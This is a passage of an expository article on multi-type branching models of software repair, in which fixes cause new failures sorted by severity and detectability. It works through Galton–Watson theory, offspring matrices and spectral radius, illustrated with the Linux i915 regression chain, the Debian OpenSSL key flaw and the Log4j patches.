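# Multi-type branching models of failures, by severity and detectability

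## Failures, fixes and the one-type branching model

A multi-type branching model of failures is a probability model of repair in systems where fixing one failure can cause others, as happens in software and in the training of AI models. The new failures may be minor or catastrophic, and maintainers may notice them at once or never. From the average number of failures of each class that a fix causes, one can calculate whether repair will end, what it will leave undiscovered, and how likely a catastrophe is along the way. The simplest version has a single class of failure and goes back to a nineteenth-century problem about surnames.

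### A chain of fixes in Linux

A chain of this kind occurred in 2010 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Ojeda (2010), in *[PATCH] intel-agp.c*, reported on 10 March that a recent kernel change locked up machines with certain Intel graphics chips. The driver was trying to access nonexistent entries in the graphics translation table, which maps addresses used by the graphics chip to locations in the computer's memory. Chris Wilson wrote a fix, dated 18 May, that limited the driver to the valid part of the table on two older chip families.

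Wilson's fix caused the next bug. Cook (2010), in *[PATCH] UBUNTU*, explained that it calculated the table's size correctly for the older chips but also changed the calculation for a newer family, the G33. Computers with Intel's Q35 chipset now hung when the driver started. In *[Bug #16294] [Q35 bisected] hang at init of i915 driver* (2010), a message to the kernel mailing list, Cook called the repair "trivial". The maintainers merged a different patch, by Tim Gardner, and with it another machine crashed while booting. Daniel Vetter, the driver's main developer, wrote the patch that finally worked. In the bug-tracker entry for the first bug, *Crash when accessing nonexistent GTT entries in i915* (2010), he asked users to test the new code because he wanted to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". A regression is a bug in which a change breaks a feature that used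 to work.

Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, reconstructed the sequence and put its length at 290 days, from the report of the first bug to the last fix. They also found that the change behind Ojeda's lock-up was itself meant to correct failures in the BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer, so all three bugs were side effects of fixes. Such chains are uncommon, since only 60 of the 2,630 commits (recorded changes to the code) in their data both fixed one regression and introduced another.

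### Failure, fix, offspring, generation

In the model, a *failure* is an unwanted behaviour of a system together with the defect that causes it, counted as one unit. Engineers who study dependability usually keep the two apart. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a fault as the cause, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to trouble, and a failure as the event in which the service departs from correct service. These distinctions are needed because a fault can lie dormant for a long time and many errors never reach the user. A model of repair can combine the defect and the behaviour because removing the defect removes the behaviour. In this model, a failure therefore exists from the moment the defect enters the system, even if nobody has yet seen anything go wrong.

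A *fix* is a change made to remove a known failure. The new failures that a fix causes are its *offspring*. Each *generation* consists of the failures caused by fixes for the previous generation. If Ojeda's lock-up is generation 0, the hang on the Q35 machines is generation 1 and the crash at boot is generation 2. Vetter's patch had no offspring in the chain that Xiao and colleagues traced. The count could equally start at the BIOS failures, which would add a generation.

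This family-tree picture assumes that one change causes each failure and one change removes it. That is mostly true in the Linux data. Xiao and colleagues knew both the introducing and the fixing commits for 1,128 regressions, and 91.8% of these had exactly one of each. A fix that fails outright also fits the picture if we treat the surviving defect as an offspring of the same kind as its parent.

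### The one-type process

Suppose first that all failures are alike. Each fix then causes 0, 1, 2 or more new failures with probabilities p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, the same probabilities for every fix, and the result of one fix has no influence on the result of another. Mathematicians know this as the Galton–Watson process, a name that the probabilist T. E. Harris coined in 1948. The number that governs it is the mean number of offspring per fix,

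m = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …

Athreya and Ney (2011) give the basic theorem in *T. E. Harris and Branching Processes*. If m is below 1, the chain of fixes and new failures ends with probability 1. The same holds if m equals 1, unless every fix causes exactly one new failure, in which case the chain never ends. If m is above 1, the chain has a positive probability of never ending.

For m below 1 the reason is short. One failure leads on average to m failures in the first generation, m² in the second and mⁿ in the nth. The probability that generation n contains any failure at all cannot be larger than the average number of failures in it, so that probability shrinks to zero along with mⁿ. Adding up the generations gives the expected size of the whole chain, with the original failure included:

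1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

If m = 0.2, five fixes together cause an average of one new failure, and each original failure leads to an average of 1/0.8 = 1.25 failures, counting itself. If m = 0.8, this average rises to 1/0.2 = 5. The table shows what happens to a backlog of 100 failures at each of these illustrative values.

| Mean offspring m (illustrative) | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 10 | Expected total, with the first 100 |
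|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 0.8 | about 0.00001 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 64 | 51.2 | 10.7 | 500 |

Both backlogs clear. The expected size of a generation falls below one failure in the third generation at m = 0.2 and in the twenty-first at m = 0.8. If each generation took about 97 days, the average per bug in the Linux chain, the first team would need between nine and ten months and the second more than five years. The expected total per original failure also becomes more sensitive to m as m grows. Going from 0.2 to 0.3 raises it from 1.25 to about 1.43, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it from 5 to 10.

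Systems with the same average of 5 failures per chain can behave very differently. In one system, a fix might cause one new failure with probability 0.8 and otherwise none. In another, a fix might cause eight new failures with probability 0.1 and otherwise none. In both, m is 0.8. Chains of moderate length are common in the first system. In the second, nine chains in ten end with the first fix, so a team could believe for a long time that its fixes were safe. The remaining chains average 41 failures (the original, plus eight new ones that lead to an average of five each, counting themselves).

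At m = 1 the chain ends with probability 1, but every generation has an expected size of one, so the expected total is infinite. If the number of offspring has finite variance, the probability that the chain is still running after n generations falls only in proportion to 1/n. Athreya and Ney trace this result to Kolmogorov and Yaglom. A maintainer in this position is certain to finish eventually, but may have to make a very large number of fixes first.

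Above 1 the chain may still end, by luck. Let q be the probability that a chain starting from one failure dies out. For this to happen, the chain that starts from each offspring of the first fix must die out too, and since these chains are independent,

q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …

Suppose that a fix causes no new failures with probability 0.4 and two with probability 0.6, so that m = 1.2. The equation becomes q = 0.4 + 0.6q², which has two solutions, 1 and 2/3, and the smaller one is correct. Francis Galton and Henry Watson, who studied the survival of the surnames of British peers, found the equation in 1874 but missed the smaller root, and so concluded that every surname must eventually disappear. A chain that begins with one failure has a 2/3 probability of ending. If there are ten failures at the start, all ten lines must die out, and the probability drops to (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%.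 A supercritical process, one with m above 1, can therefore look harmless while there are few failures to repair.

The mean m cannot be estimated from the driver chain alone, because Xiao and colleagues picked it to illustrate a long sequence, and an estimate would have to include all the fixes that caused no further problems. The chain also casts some doubt on the assumption of independence. All its patches dealt with the size of the same table, so one developer's misunderstanding of the hardware could easily carry over into the next developer's patch. The process is a first approximation, and the formulas above hold only while m stays the same from one generation to the next.

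### What a single mean hides

The one-type process counts every failure equally, whether it is a misspelt button label or a silent loss of customers' data. Two teams whose fixes each cause 0.2 new failures on average have the same m and the same expected total of 1.25, even if one team's new failures are all misspelt labels and the other's are all lost data.

A second gap concerns the end of the chain. In the one-type process somebody fixes every failure, but in practice nobody fixes a failure that nobody has found. Such a failure stays in the system and has no offspring, because no one makes the change that would cause them. Repairs can therefore stop while failures remain, and to the developers this looks the same as success. When the chain ends "with probability 1", the sequence of fixes and new failures is certain to stop, but the system may still contain failures.

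The side effects of a fix can also differ in kind from the failure it removed. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that 29% of 100 repairs to deep-learning programs on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow introduced a new bug, defined as one of a different type from the original.

Two distinctions fill these gaps. The first is severity. A failure is *minor* if the people affected can absorb and repair the harm, and *catastrophic* if they cannot. The same defect can fall in either class. Losing a day's records, for example, is minor for a firm with good backups and may be catastrophic for one without. Avižienis and colleagues use the same two words for the ends of a scale, defining a minor failure as one whose harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, and a catastrophic failure as one whose harm is orders of magnitude larger, or beyond comparison. Real failures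 also fall in between, so two levels are a simplification.

The second distinction is detectability. A failure is *visible* if the checks in use, such as tests, reviews and users' reports, find it promptly, and *hidden* if they find it late or never. Avižienis and colleagues define detectability more narrowly, by whether the system's own detection mechanisms signal the failure to the user.

By these definitions the three Linux bugs were minor, and visible to anyone with the affected hardware, since a computer that hangs at startup is hard to overlook. Even so, the report of the Q35 hang came 38 days after the date on Wilson's patch, and the report of the crash at boot came 46 days after the date on Gardner's. Whether these reports count as prompt depends on how much harm a failure can do before it is reported.

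No single published source appears to set out the full model, in which fixes cause the new failures and the types combine severity with detectability, though one may exist. Its parts come from branching-process theory and models of software reliability. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Systems* (2017) and *Influence of Clustering on Cascading Failures in Interdependent Systems* (2017) both use multi-type branching processes, but in both, failures spread directly between components, without repairs. *Closed source versus open source in a model of software bug dynamics* does include fixes that can cause failures. In its model, a programmer's change repairs a faulty part with one probability and breaks a working part with another. Tiwari and Sharma (2024), in *Growth model for detection and removal of faults having different severity*, come closer to the full model's types, with four classes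 of fault and imperfect debugging, meaning repairs that can go wrong. But they use "severity" to mean how hard a fault is to detect and remove, not how much harm it does.

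## Sorting failures into classes and building the offspring matrix

Engineers already sort failures by how much harm they do and how easy they are to find. One common method scores each failure numerically and multiplies the scores, while an international safety standard assigns it to one of four classes. The branching model requires classes because it must record what a fix leads to, which a failure's rank doesn't show.

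### Scores in failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways a product or process could fail and decides which to work on first. Wheeler (2011) describes the usual procedure, in which the team rates each problem from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection in advance, where 10 means severe, very likely to occur or impossible to detect. The team then multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number (RPN) and picks the problem with the largest RPN.

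The severity rating measures the consequences if the failure happens, and a high rating calls for a safer design. Occurrence measures how often the cause is likely to arise, and better parts or processes can make it less frequent. Detection measures the controls between the maker and the customer. HBK's *Examining Risk Priority Numbers in FMEA* defines it as the likelihood of detecting the cause before it reaches the end user, and a bad rating calls for more tests.

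Multiplying the ratings hides which of these remedies a problem needs. Suppose two failures are equally likely, each with an occurrence rating of 5. One could kill the user, but almost any inspection would catch it, so the team gives it 10 for severity and 2 for detection. The other is a cosmetic flaw that inspectors nearly always miss, so it gets 2 for severity and 10 for detection. Both have an RPN of 100. In the branching model, the deadly failure would be catastrophic and visible, and the cosmetic one minor and hidden. Such ties are common, since the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings give only 120 different products.

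Multiplying ratings is also doubtful arithmetic. Quality Digest explains that the ratings are ranks, which put the levels in order but do not establish that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. Without equal steps, even adding the ratings has no meaning. Suppose one problem has ratings of 10, 2 and 2, with a product of 40, and another has 5, 3 and 3, with a product of 45. The second problem ranks higher. If the team had labelled the top level of severity 20 instead of 10, the order of the levels would be the same, but the first problem would score 80 and rank above the second. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* grants that the method is easy to apply and well documented, but calls it "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

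A team that needs only a rough order of work may accept these defects, and it still has the separate ratings on its worksheet. In a model of repair, the product would be useless as a label because the fixes for all failures with an RPN of 100 have nothing in common. The model instead defines its classes by severity and detectability as separate ratings. Occurrence needs no label because the model calculates how many failures arise in each class.

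### The four classes of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep people safe. The examples in Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* include airbags, automatic train stops and the emergency shutdown systems of chemical plants. These systems are idle most of the time, so they can stop working without anybody noticing until an emergency.

The standard therefore classifies each failure as dangerous or safe, and as detected or undetected. According to Iddir (2015), who paraphrases its definitions, a failure is *dangerous* if it could put the safety system in a dangerous state or prevent it from doing its job, and *safe* otherwise. For example, a shutdown system fails safely if it stops the plant for no reason, though some production is lost, and dangerously if it would not stop the plant in an emergency. A failure is *detected* if diagnostic tests, periodic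 tests or an operator's intervention reveal it. Some textbooks count only automatic diagnostic tests, so the meaning of "detected" depends on which checks are included.

The two splits together give four classes, and each calls for a different response. Operators can repair a dangerous detected failure before an emergency occurs. A dangerous undetected failure leaves the plant without protection while everyone believes it is protected, and designers have to limit how often this happens.

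The standard also uses the classes to calculate summary figures. *Diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous failures that the diagnostic tests detect. The sixth part of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), includes a worked example. Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous* explains the *safe failure fraction*, which is the number of safe failures plus detected dangerous failures, divided by the total number of safe and dangerous failures. This fraction limits a design even when the hardware meets the standard's targets for the probability of failure.

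Suppose a device has 60 safe failures, 30 dangerous detected failures and 10 dangerous undetected failures over a long period. Its safe failure fraction is 90%. If the designers add components that produce another 100 safe failures, the fraction rises to 95%, but there are still 10 dangerous undetected failures. An engineer can see this from the counts for each class but not from the percentage alone.

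The branching model's classes have the same two-by-two form as the standard's but different definitions. In the standard, a "dangerous" failure is the loss of a safety function, whether or not any harm follows, so an airbag that will not inflate has failed dangerously even if the car never crashes. "Catastrophic" in the model refers to the harm itself. The standard also does not classify failures by what their repair causes. This is reasonable for worn-out hardware, because a technician usually replaces a broken sensor with another of the same design, but a programmer who fixes a bug writes code that nobody has run before and that may cause new failures.

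### When a class is a valid type

A class of failures is a valid type if all its members share an offspring distribution. For example, fixes for any two minor visible failures must have the same probability of causing no new failures, the same probability of causing one minor hidden failure and no others, and so on for every possible combination. The failures may differ in every other way. The matrix M uses only the averages, so expected numbers require only that the averages agree, but the probability that a chain ends early depends on the whole distribution.

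Failures with the same severity and detectability don't necessarily meet this condition. Suppose that half of a team's minor visible failures are misspelt labels, whose fixes never cause new failures, and half are timing errors, whose fixes each cause 1.2 new timing errors on average. The average over the class is 0.6, so a single-type calculation starting from 100 failures predicts 60, then 36, then about 22. But the 50 timing errors lead to 60 new ones, then 72, then about 86. The prediction is right for the first generation but too low after that, because all the new failures are timing errors. Splitting the class into labels and timing errors corrects this.

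A model with four types has 16 matrix entries to estimate, and one with eight has 64, many of them for fixes so rare that a team may see only a handful in a year. A modeller therefore wants the smallest number of types that roughly satisfies the condition.

Severity matters to convergence only if fixes of severe failures have different offspring from fixes of mild ones. Suppose somebody finds and fixes every failure, and each fix causes on average 0.3 minor and 0.1 catastrophic failures, whatever the severity of the failure it removes. A backlog of 100 then leads on average to 40 new failures, and then to 16, however many of the 100 were catastrophic. To determine whether repair ends, we can merge the two classes into one with a mean of 0.4 new failures per fix.

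Now suppose that fixing a catastrophic failure causes three times as many new failures as fixing a minor one, with an average of 0.9 minor and 0.3 catastrophic. A backlog of 100 minor failures still leads to 40 in the first generation, 30 minor and 10 catastrophic. But fixing the 30 minor failures causes 12 more, and fixing the 10 catastrophic ones causes another 12. The second generation therefore has 24 failures instead of 16, so the model now has to keep the two severities separate.

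It is unclear whether fixing a severe failure produces more or fewer offspring than fixing a less severe one. A team may rush the repair or need to change more code, either of which would raise the number of offspring. It may also assign its best engineers and review every line, which would lower the number. Even where severity doesn't affect convergence, the model still includes it to track harm.

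### Detectability depends on the checks

A failure's detectability depends on which checks are run, just as its severity depends on who is harmed. A reviewer may spot a misleading error message that passes every automated test, and an automated test may reveal a rounding error that no reviewer would find by reading.

When a team changes its checks, some failures change class even though the code is the same. Suppose each fix of a minor visible failure has caused an average of 0.20 minor visible and 0.10 minor hidden failures, and the team introduces a test that promptly finds half of the hidden ones. Each fix now causes an average of 0.25 minor visible and 0.05 minor hidden failures, which is still 0.30 in total. The failures that remain hidden are likely to be the half that is harder to find, so the chance of finding a given hidden failure may fall.

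An offspring matrix describes a system together with the people who maintain it and the checks they use at the time. Anyone who reuses entries from another team, or from the same team before it bought a new testing tool, needs a reason to think the checks are comparable.

### The formula for one entry

The entry M_ij is the mean number of type-j failures caused by each type-i failure. It depends on how often type-i failures are found so that they can be fixed, how often the fixes work, and how often the fixes cause new failures.

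The first input is d_i, the probability that somebody finds a type-i failure and makes a fix for it. It is close to 1 for most visible failures, though maintainers often know of minor ones that they never fix. It is lower for hidden failures but need not be zero, since people find some of them late.

The probability that the fix does not work and the failure returns as the same type is r_i. The mean number of new type-j failures that a fix of a type-i failure causes is a_ij, averaged over all fixes, successful or not. Both d_i and r_i lie between 0 and 1, and a_ij can be any non-negative number.

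With probability 1 − d_i nobody makes a fix, and the failure has no offspring. With probability d_i somebody does, and the expected number of type-j offspring is a_ij, plus r_i if j is the type the fix was meant to remove. This gives

M_ij = d_i (a_ij + r_i δ_ij)

The Kronecker delta δ_ij equals 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, so a returning failure is added only in the column of its own type.

A failed fix sometimes changes the type of the failure it leaves behind. For example, a programmer who suppresses an error message without removing the error turns a visible failure into a hidden one. The surviving failure then counts toward a_ij, under its new type, and not toward r_i.

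Keeping d_i separate from the other terms matters when someone fills in the table from records. A maintenance log lists fixes, so an average taken from it is a_ij, possibly with the returns included. Getting the number of offspring per failure still requires multiplying by d_i, and the log omits the failures that nobody found.

### An illustrative 4 × 4 table

Two levels of severity and two of detectability give four types of failure. The inputs in the next table are invented to show how the calculation works. Measured values exist for some of them, mainly for how often software fixes go wrong.

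| Type of the failure fixed (illustrative values) | d: found and fixed | r: returns | New minor visible | New minor hidden | New catastrophic visible | New catastrophic hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor visible | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Minor hidden | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Catastrophic visible | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Catastrophic hidden | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

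The last four columns are the values of a_ij. In the top row, fixing a minor visible failure causes on average 0.20 new minor visible failures, and the original returns with probability 0.10. Since maintainers fix nine in ten failures of this type, the first entry of M is 0.9 × (0.20 + 0.10) = 0.27. The last entry in that row is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, with no term for returns because a returning failure keeps its original type. The other entries follow in the same way.

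| M (illustrative): offspring per failure | Minor visible | Minor hidden | Catastrophic visible | Catastrophic hidden | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor visible | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.387 |
| Minor hidden | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.128 |
| Catastrophic visible | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Catastrophic hidden | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The bottom row has the smallest total, 0.11, because maintainers find and fix only one in ten catastrophic hidden failures. Yet fixing such a failure is riskier than fixing any other kind in this example. Each fix introduces 0.9 new failures on average and has a 0.2 chance that the old one returns, for an expected total of 1.1. Small entries in a table of this kind can mean either that fixes are safe or that they are rare, and readers need the separate values of d, r and a to distinguish the two.

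To get from one generation to the next, multiply the number of failures of each type by the entries in its row and add up the columns. Suppose that a system starts with 100 minor visible, 50 minor hidden, 4 catastrophic visible and 10 catastrophic hidden failures. The expected number of new minor visible failures is

100 × 0.27 + 50 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.40 + 10 × 0.04 = 32

The other columns give 13.1 minor hidden, 3.1 catastrophic visible and 1.6 catastrophic hidden failures. The expected total for the first generation is therefore 49.8 failures, down from 164 at the start. Repeating the multiplication gives the expected failures in later generations. The eigenvalues of M, which can be calculated from the table, determine whether the failures die out.

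Of the 4.7 new catastrophic failures, 2.7 come from fixes of minor visible failures. The relevant entries in the top row are only 0.018 and 0.009, but they apply to 100 failures. The four catastrophic visible failures contribute 1.2, despite having far larger entries. A team that carefully reviews only its emergency repairs would overlook the routine fixes, which cause more of the catastrophic failures in this example.

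### A silenced warning and guessable keys

In 2006 a routine fix of this kind went badly wrong in Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system. The fix was to OpenSSL, a library that programs use to encrypt connections and generate secret keys. In April a user reported that Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, was giving warnings about OpenSSL's random number generator (Edge, 2008, *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*). The library was using memory before any known value had been stored there. The warnings were a nuisance to developers, because a flood of them can hide a real error, but they did not harm ordinary users, so they count as a minor visible failure in the model.

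Kurt Roeckx, the Debian maintainer, traced the warnings to two lines of code and asked on an OpenSSL mailing list whether he could remove both. He wrote that he had no idea what effect this would have on the generator. One of the few replies, from an openssl.org address, favoured removing them if it helped with debugging.

The lines looked the same but had different functions. Both mixed data into the pool from which the generator produces random numbers. *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) explains that one line only added whatever happened to be in an output buffer, and OpenSSL already had a setting to switch it off. The other added all the unpredictable data that a program had collected for the purpose. *The actual change*, a message in Debian's discussion of the bug, describes the first line as safe to remove and the second as "most certainly" not. Without the second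 line, the only unpredictable input left was the running program's ID number. SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers, could then have only 32,767 different keys of any given type and size, so an attacker could generate them all in advance.

The new failure was hard to detect. Each key looked random, and Cox wrote in a comment below his article that the generator would have passed any single-process test he could imagine. But two computers had a good chance of producing the same keys, which a test on one computer could not reveal. He also argued that the identification number had made matters worse, because without it the generator would have produced the same output every time and somebody would probably have noticed much sooner.

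*New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), the advisory that announced the problem on 13 May 2008, dates Debian's first upload of a faulty version to 17 September 2006, 604 days earlier. Luciano Bello, who reported the problem, said he had found it by accident while generating prime numbers, according to an online chat quoted by a commenter below Cox's article. According to *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024), its author had found the problem nearly a year before Bello and told nobody. The model does not count that earlier discovery towards d because it did not lead to a fix. The advisory also promised a program for detecting weak keys, and once people could run it, the weakness became easy for anyone to find.

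Whether the failure was catastrophic depends on what happened to each victim. *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) explains that an attacker with a server's private key could impersonate the server and in many cases decrypt its traffic without detection. Correcting the code left the existing keys in place, so administrators also had to replace them. Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers every day and found vulnerable certificates on 751 of them. Of the servers that were vulnerable on the fourth day after the announcement, 30% were still vulnerable almost six months later. Replacing the key did not fully protect a server, because an attacker could still use the old one with any client that did not check whether it had been revoked.

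Some weak keys lasted much longer. Böck (2024, *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*) scanned 355,055 keys used to sign email and found 855 that came from the faulty generator. However, Edge wrote in the week of the announcement that nobody had reported an attack. An administrator who replaced the keys in time suffered only inconvenience. The case for calling the failure catastrophic is that confidential messages cannot be made secret again once an attacker has decrypted them, and a victim might never learn of the attack.

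On this classification, the Debian change is a case of a minor visible failure whose fix caused a catastrophic hidden one. It proves that the corresponding entry of M is above zero, but estimating the entry's size would require also counting all the fixes of harmless warnings that caused no such failure. The case also shows that the offspring depend on how people fix a failure. Another participant on the mailing list had reported that compiling OpenSSL with its existing setting removed the warnings. If Roeckx had done the same, he would have fixed the same failure without removing the essential line.

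### The Log4j patches of December 2021

Log4j is a free library, maintained by the Apache Software Foundation, that records what a program does. Java developers have built it into thousands of other software packages. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) traces the vulnerability to a feature that the maintainers accepted in 2013, which let Log4j fetch data through a Java directory service. Attackers who could get specially written text into the records could make the program load and run code from a server of their choice. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw on 24 November 2021, and another party made it public before the first patch was available.

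Four patches followed in quick succession, each for a separately catalogued vulnerability. The details in the next table come from Apache's list, which rates severity on a standard scale from 0 to 10.

| Vulnerability | Patch | Earliest affected version | Severity score | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-44228 | 2.15.0 | 2.0-beta9 | 10.0 | The original failure |
| CVE-2021-45046 | 2.16.0 | 2.0-beta9 | 9.0, at first 3.7 | Left by an incomplete fix |
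| CVE-2021-45105 | 2.17.0 | 2.0-alpha1 | 5.9 | An older defect |
| CVE-2021-44832 | 2.17.1 | 2.0-beta7 | 6.6 | An older defect |

Only one of the three later vulnerabilities came from a fix, although the sequence looks like a chain in which each patch caused the next problem. The other two are older than the original vulnerability, so its fix cannot have caused them. CVE-2021-45105, which let an attacker crash a program with text that referred to itself endlessly, was already present in 2.0-alpha1. CVE-2021-44832, which required the ability to change Log4j's configuration, goes back to 2.0-beta7. Both belong to generation 0 in the model, and counting them as offspring would raise the number of failures caused by fixes from one to three.

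CVE-2021-45046 does belong in the matrix, because r_i represents the case where a fix removes only part of a failure and the rest needs another fix. Apache describes the fix in 2.15.0 as incomplete in certain non-default configurations, where attackers could still run code in some environments. On 13 December, Apache released 2.16.0, which removed lookups in log messages. Apache's source text for the same list gives 2.17.0 as the first corrected version, which would mean that 2.16.0 was also affected and the failure returned twice.

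The matrix entry for the incomplete Log4j fix depends on which checks we use to judge detectability. The original flaw was catastrophic, and it was hidden because the checks in use had missed it for about eight years. By those same checks, the flaw that the first patch left behind was also catastrophic and hidden, so it belongs on the diagonal of M. But by December 2021 many security researchers were examining Log4j, and they found the remaining flaw quickly. By the checks in use then, the flaw was visible, so it belongs in the off-diagonal entry for catastrophic hidden failures that produce catastrophic visible ones.

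Severity is also hard to classify. Apache first scored the remaining flaw at 3.7, because it seemed only to let attackers disrupt a program, then raised the score to 9.0 after researchers found ways to run code with it. Someone who filled in the table before the correction would have recorded the offspring as a minor failure. One incomplete patch could therefore have ended up in three different cells of the same row. Organisations may also disagree about severity at the same time. Bitnami's *Security Notices* rate CVE-2021-45105 at 7.5, while Apache gives it 5.9.

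The illustrative table assumes that fixes of catastrophic failures fail twice as often as fixes of minor ones. Haste is one possible reason. The Log4j maintainers had to finish their patch when the flaw was already public and attackers could use it, but one case cannot establish the rate. Urgency can also make a team's repairs look worse than they are, because people search the code harder and find more old defects. The two older defects in Log4j had been there for years and were found because the first vulnerability drew so many researchers to the code. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that these further discoveries led to "patching fatigue" among people who had to install repeated updates. In the model, this extra work came mostly from a rise in d, the chance of finding failures that already existed.

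## Why the spectral radius, not the count ratio, decides convergence

When failures come in several types, the spectral radius ρ of the offspring matrix replaces m as the number that determines whether repair converges. The simplest measure of progress is the *count ratio*, the number of failures in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation, regardless of type. With a single type, its expected value is m, so a ratio that stays below 1 suggests that repair is converging. With several types, the ratio can stay below 1 for many generations in a system whose failures will later multiply, and it can jump above 4 in a system whose failures are about to die out.

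### Expected numbers after n generations

Let Zₙ be the row of numbers that gives the failures of each type in generation n. Each type-i failure causes M_ij type-j failures on average, so the expected next generation, given the present one, is

E[Zₙ₊₁ | Zₙ] = ZₙM

Multiplying a row by a matrix in this way is the calculation already used for the table with four types. Averaging over everything that could have happened up to generation n gives E[Zₙ₊₁] = E[Zₙ]M. The starting backlog Z₀ is known, so applying this step n times gives

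E[Zₙ] = Z₀Mⁿ

Here Mⁿ is the product of n copies of M. Its entry in row i, column j is the mean number of type-j failures that a single type-i failure leads to after exactly n generations. The formula holds whether or not the fixes are independent, because it only adds up averages, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the quantities depend on one another.

Morand (2026), in *Multi-type Galton-Watson processes in dynamical environments*, credits Bartlett with a two-type branching process in 1946 and Kolmogorov and Dmitriev with the general multi-type process in 1947. Writers differ on whether parents belong in the rows or the columns of M, and Morand uses both conventions in the same paper. The choice does not affect ρ, but anyone copying a formula should check which convention its source uses.

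### Two examples in which the first count misleads

The next table describes two invented systems. Maintainers in both find and fix every failure, so we can ignore detectability and use only two types, minor and catastrophic.

| Illustrative values | New minor | New catastrophic | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A, fix of a minor failure | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Example A, fix of a catastrophic failure | 3 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
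| Example B, fix of a minor failure | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Example B, fix of a catastrophic failure | 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 |

Suppose system A starts with 100 minor failures. Fixing them causes, on average, 60 minor and 5 catastrophic failures. In the second generation, the expected numbers are 60 × 0.6 + 5 × 3 = 51 minor and 60 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.9 = 7.5 catastrophic failures.

| Example A, generation | Minor | Catastrophic | Total | Count ratio | Catastrophic share |
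|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – | 0% |
| 1 | 60 | 5 | 65 | 0.65 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 51 | 7.5 | 58.5 | 0.90 | 12.8% |
| 3 | 53.1 | 9.3 | 62.4 | 1.07 | 14.9% |
| 4 | 59.8 | 11.0 | 70.8 | 1.13 | 15.6% |
| 5 | 68.9 | 12.9 | 81.8 | 1.16 | 15.8% |

After two generations the team has cut its backlog by more than 40%, but then the total starts to rise. It passes the original 100 in the seventh generation and 1,000 in the twenty-second, and the expected number grows without limit.

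System B starts with 10 catastrophic failures. Fixing them causes 40 minor and 2 catastrophic failures, so the backlog more than quadruples to 42. The next totals are 21.2, 11.4 and 6.1, and they keep falling toward zero. A manager who judged the two teams on their first generation would be wrong about both, praising the first and probably stopping the second from making more fixes.

Neither type of failure in system A could keep itself going alone, since a minor failure leads to 0.6 others of its own type and a catastrophic one to 0.9, both below 1. The growth comes from the loop between the two types. One catastrophic failure and its line of purely catastrophic descendants total 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 failures on average. Fixing those ten causes 30 minor failures, which with their own minor descendants make 30/(1 − 0.6) = 75. Fixing the 75 causes 75 × 0.05 = 3.75 new catastrophic failures, so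 one trip around the loop turns one catastrophic failure into 3.75. In system B, the same calculation gives 1.25 catastrophic failures, then 5 minor ones, then 7.1 with their minor descendants, and then 0.14 new catastrophic ones.

For two types this is a complete test. If M₁₁ and M₂₂ are both below 1, the expected numbers grow exactly when

M₁₂M₂₁ / ((1 − M₁₁)(1 − M₂₂))

is above 1. With four types there are many overlapping loops, and eigenvalues take account of all of them at once.

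### Eigenvalues and the Perron–Frobenius theorem

Suppose that a backlog has a mix of types that repair leaves unchanged, so that each generation has the same proportions as the one before and every count has merely been multiplied by the same number λ. In symbols,

vM = λv

where v is the row of counts. A number λ for which this equation has a solution other than all zeros is an *eigenvalue* of M, and v is a *left eigenvector*, so called because it stands to the left of the matrix. For two types the eigenvalues are the roots of

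λ² − (M₁₁ + M₂₂)λ + (M₁₁M₂₂ − M₁₂M₂₁) = 0

The characteristic equation for system A is λ² − 1.5λ + 0.39 = 0, with roots (1.5 ± √0.69)/2, or about 1.165 and 0.335. For system B it is λ² − 0.5λ − 0.02 = 0, with roots of about 0.537 and −0.037. The spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value among these eigenvalues, so it is about 1.165 for A and 0.537 for B.

The two eigenvalues explain the odd start in each example. Any backlog in a two-type system with distinct eigenvalues is a sum of two parts, each of which changes by a constant factor per generation. For the 100 minor failures in system A, the expected total in generation n is

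38.0 × 1.165ⁿ + 62.0 × 0.335ⁿ

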